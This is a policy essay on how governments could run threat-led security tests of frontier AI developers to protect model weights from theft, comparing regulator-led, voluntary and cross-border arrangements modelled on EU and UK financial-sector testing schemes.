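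Suppose the NSA knows that a foreign group has been bribing data-centre technicians. It could brief the cleared testers in a secure room and also write a "tearline", a declassified version of the intelligence that leaves out the source. Mitch and colleagues suggest both methods for sharing threat information with developers, but note that people with clearances can pass on little to their colleagues. Clearances are normally for US citizens, and the agency that investigates applicants has a backlog. The developer's British security manager would therefore see only the tearline, which might contain only a recommendation that the testers start with a technician's access.

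The test could stall here for months while the NSA decides what it can release. Under the EU's rules, a firm must choose at least three scenarios, one of which may involve a future or invented threat. The regulator could adapt this approach to avoid the delay, starting with scenarios from a commercial intelligence company and reserving one place for the NSA's.

The testers begin in Ireland, move towards the machines that store the weights and try to send out a harmless file as large as the weights. An American statute does not protect them in Ireland, so they need permission from both the developer and the data-centre company. If the data-centre company refuses, the developer can give the testers an account on the machines it rents, and the test leaves out only the part of the attack that crosses the company's equipment. If the company's night staff start to raise the alarm, its representative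 in the control group has to contain the response without revealing the test.

Suppose half the file gets out before an alert sounds. The regulator sees the full findings and orders the developer to repair its detection system. The other weakness is that the data-centre company lets technicians work alone. That company is Irish, so the regulator has no power over it, but can instead tell the developer to renegotiate its contract or move the weights elsewhere. Either could take a long time, so this weakness would probably cause the longest delay.

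The NSA would want the test results. Mitch and colleagues outline a process in which a lead agency passes a tearline to developers, collects their replies (including from those that found nothing), removes the names and sends the results back to the intelligence agencies. The regulator could take the lead agency's place. The NSA would then learn whether the attack worked without receiving a file that officials could use against a named developer in a contract dispute.

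### An AI institute and willing developers

The second arrangement needs no new law. CAISI invites the same developer to a test, a red team from the NSA or CISA carries it out, and nobody can impose a penalty.

Mitch and colleagues recommend starting with a conversation about the aims, the limits and who may see the findings. They also want one federal agency to be the developers' main contact. Others have proposed CAISI for that role, but Mitch and colleagues think CISA or the NSA may be better suited to work that relies on intelligence.

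The arrangement could stall because the developer with the weakest security has the most reason to decline an invitation to be tested. If that developer accepts, it may have to wait for a team, because the agencies are short of testers.

Government testers already have clearances, so the NSA would not have to brief an outside company. But the test would probably cover less. The Irish data-centre company is unlikely to want an American intelligence agency on machines near its other customers' machines, and the Irish government might object too. A CISA team would cause less alarm but would still need permission. The easiest compromise would be to test the California office and stop at the connection to Ireland, but then the building that holds the weights would not be tested.

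After the attack, the red team gives the developer a list of repairs in order of priority. Suppose the most important one would delay the next model by six weeks. CAISI can argue for the repair and offer a second test, but the developer can release the model first or leave the programme. The developer would still know more about its weaknesses than before, and a conscientious company would fix many of them, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

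With the developer's consent, the agencies could publish anonymised findings to help other companies, as Mitch and colleagues suggest. Anonymity is harder to preserve with a handful of developers than with thousands of banks or factories, because even mentioning technicians in a rented Irish data centre might identify the company.

### One test in several countries

The EU has detailed rules for how authorities in different countries share a test. If a Dutch payment company runs some of its important functions in Ireland, the Dutch authority decides which foreign authorities to involve, based partly on where those functions are, and tells the Irish authority about the test. The Irish authority then has 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign its own test manager. The Dutch authority leads the test unless the authorities agree otherwise. As lead, it makes the necessary decisions and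 can limit how many authorities take part if too many would hinder the test.

The observers receive the scope document, the summary of findings, the repair plan and the attestation. Test managers can ask for reports without "sensitive information", which includes anything an attacker could readily use. The lead authority issues the attestation, and the others can rely on it. Companies in the same group can also have a joint test if they share computer systems. The European Commission prefers this if it saves money and the test is just as good. A developer whose subsidiaries all use one network would fit that rule well.

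CBEST is more flexible. The Bank of England says that UK regulators will work with foreign ones "as agreed at the beginning of the assessment". Governments could copy this for AI without first agreeing on a common law. But a foreign authority has no right to take part and must negotiate its role each time.

Classified intelligence makes both models harder to use for AI. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance but Ireland does not, so the NSA might share a scenario with a British authority and withhold it from the Irish one, even though the machines are in Ireland. An Irish official would then have to approve or refuse an attack without knowing the reason for it. The lead authority could at least tell the official which systems the testers might touch, what could go wrong and what the data-centre company would have to repair.

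The location of the developers causes a more lasting problem. An EU authority that observes one test may lead the next, so each has a reason to treat the others well. But most frontier developers are American, so the United States would lead nearly every test. Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris, so Britain and France have something to offer in return, but not enough to make the exchange equal. The US government could decide that it gains little by showing foreign officials the weaknesses of its most valuable companies. Britain and the EU might then order their own tests, and developers would face the duplicate testing that mutual recognition is supposed to prevent.

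### RAND's ratings of four models

Mitch and colleagues rated four ways of improving developers' security. They scored each on how well it limits the burden on industry, and the last column reverses those scores to show the burden itself.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | High | High | High |
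| Authorisation for federal use (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification (FASSO) | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements, and they draw on case studies, interviews and earlier research. The scores for security and compliance are identical in every row, so the second column adds little. The burden of industry certification is also uncertain, because it is rated "moderate" in a fuller comparison later in the study, the same as for SecureAI.

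The arrangement with a regulator is closest to SAFE-AI, except that private testers would replace the government's. The arrangement with willing developers belongs in the last row, which scored low because it helps only the companies that choose to take part. The order of the rows seems right for threat-led tests, since a developer that can refuse will sometimes do so. But the ratings don't show how large the gaps between the rows are, or whether the extra security is worth the extra burden. Mitch and colleagues leave that second judgment to the reader. They think strict government rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements if the risks are moderate.

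They also worry that developers under government rules would do the minimum needed to satisfy a checklist. A threat-led test addresses this fairly well, because a tester who has found an administrator's password can still get in when the developer has completed the checklist.

### The costs of splitting the work

When several bodies share a test, each can blame the others for a failure. If thieves copied a model's weights a year after the testers failed to reach them, the NSA could say that it had passed on everything it safely could, the testers that they had followed the approved plan, and the regulator that it had approved the plan on the NSA's advice. All three might be telling the truth. The statute should make the regulator accountable for the whole test, including any decision to go ahead without secret intelligence.

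More people would also know about the test. The EU's rules restrict that knowledge to the control group, the firm's management body, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority, and call for code names where possible. Suppose the firm, its two contractors and the regulator each have four people who know, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of letting the secret out. The chance of a leak is then about 15 per cent. If the NSA, the data-centre company and authorities in Britain and Ireland each add four people, it rises to about 28 per cent. The real figures are unknown, but every extra body adds to the risk that someone will let something slip to a defender, which can spoil a year's work.

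Dividing the role would also slow decisions. Under the EU's rules, the head of the control group and the test managers must approve changes to the attack plan. If the NSA and two foreign authorities also had to agree, testers who got stuck could lose a week or more of a 12-week attack. The outside bodies should give their views before the attack starts, within a fixed time, and leave later decisions to the regulator and the control group.

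Some splits are worth these drawbacks. Keeping the NSA's staff off the developer's network requires an extra contractor and adds some delay, but it answers much of the objection from foreign customers. Having one civilian agency run the test and another order the repairs brings less benefit, because the second agency would spend months learning what the first already knew.

### Whether a voluntary start would lead to a legal duty

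The step from voluntary to compulsory testing was fairly small in finance because the European Commission lets firms keep using the TIBER-EU framework where it is consistent with the new rules. Banks that had volunteered had less to change, which probably softened their opposition.

Voluntary tests of AI developers could be useful in the same way. After three or four tests, officials would know how to safely imitate the theft of a very large file, how long an attack needs and what counts as success. The tests could start as open exercises alongside the defenders, as Mitch and colleagues suggest, as long as covert tests followed.

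The precedents give less reason to expect a law soon. About nine years passed between the first Dutch tests and DORA, and American electricity standards stayed voluntary for decades. AI developers could also cite a voluntary programme as proof that a law is unnecessary.

CAISI could make that argument easier to check by giving the programme an end date, perhaps after three years. It should publish how many developers it has invited, how many have accepted and how many have completed their most urgent repairs, without describing any weakness. If every developer took part and made the repairs, Congress would have some reason to wait. If several refused, or released new models without repairing serious weaknesses, the case for a legal duty would be much stronger.
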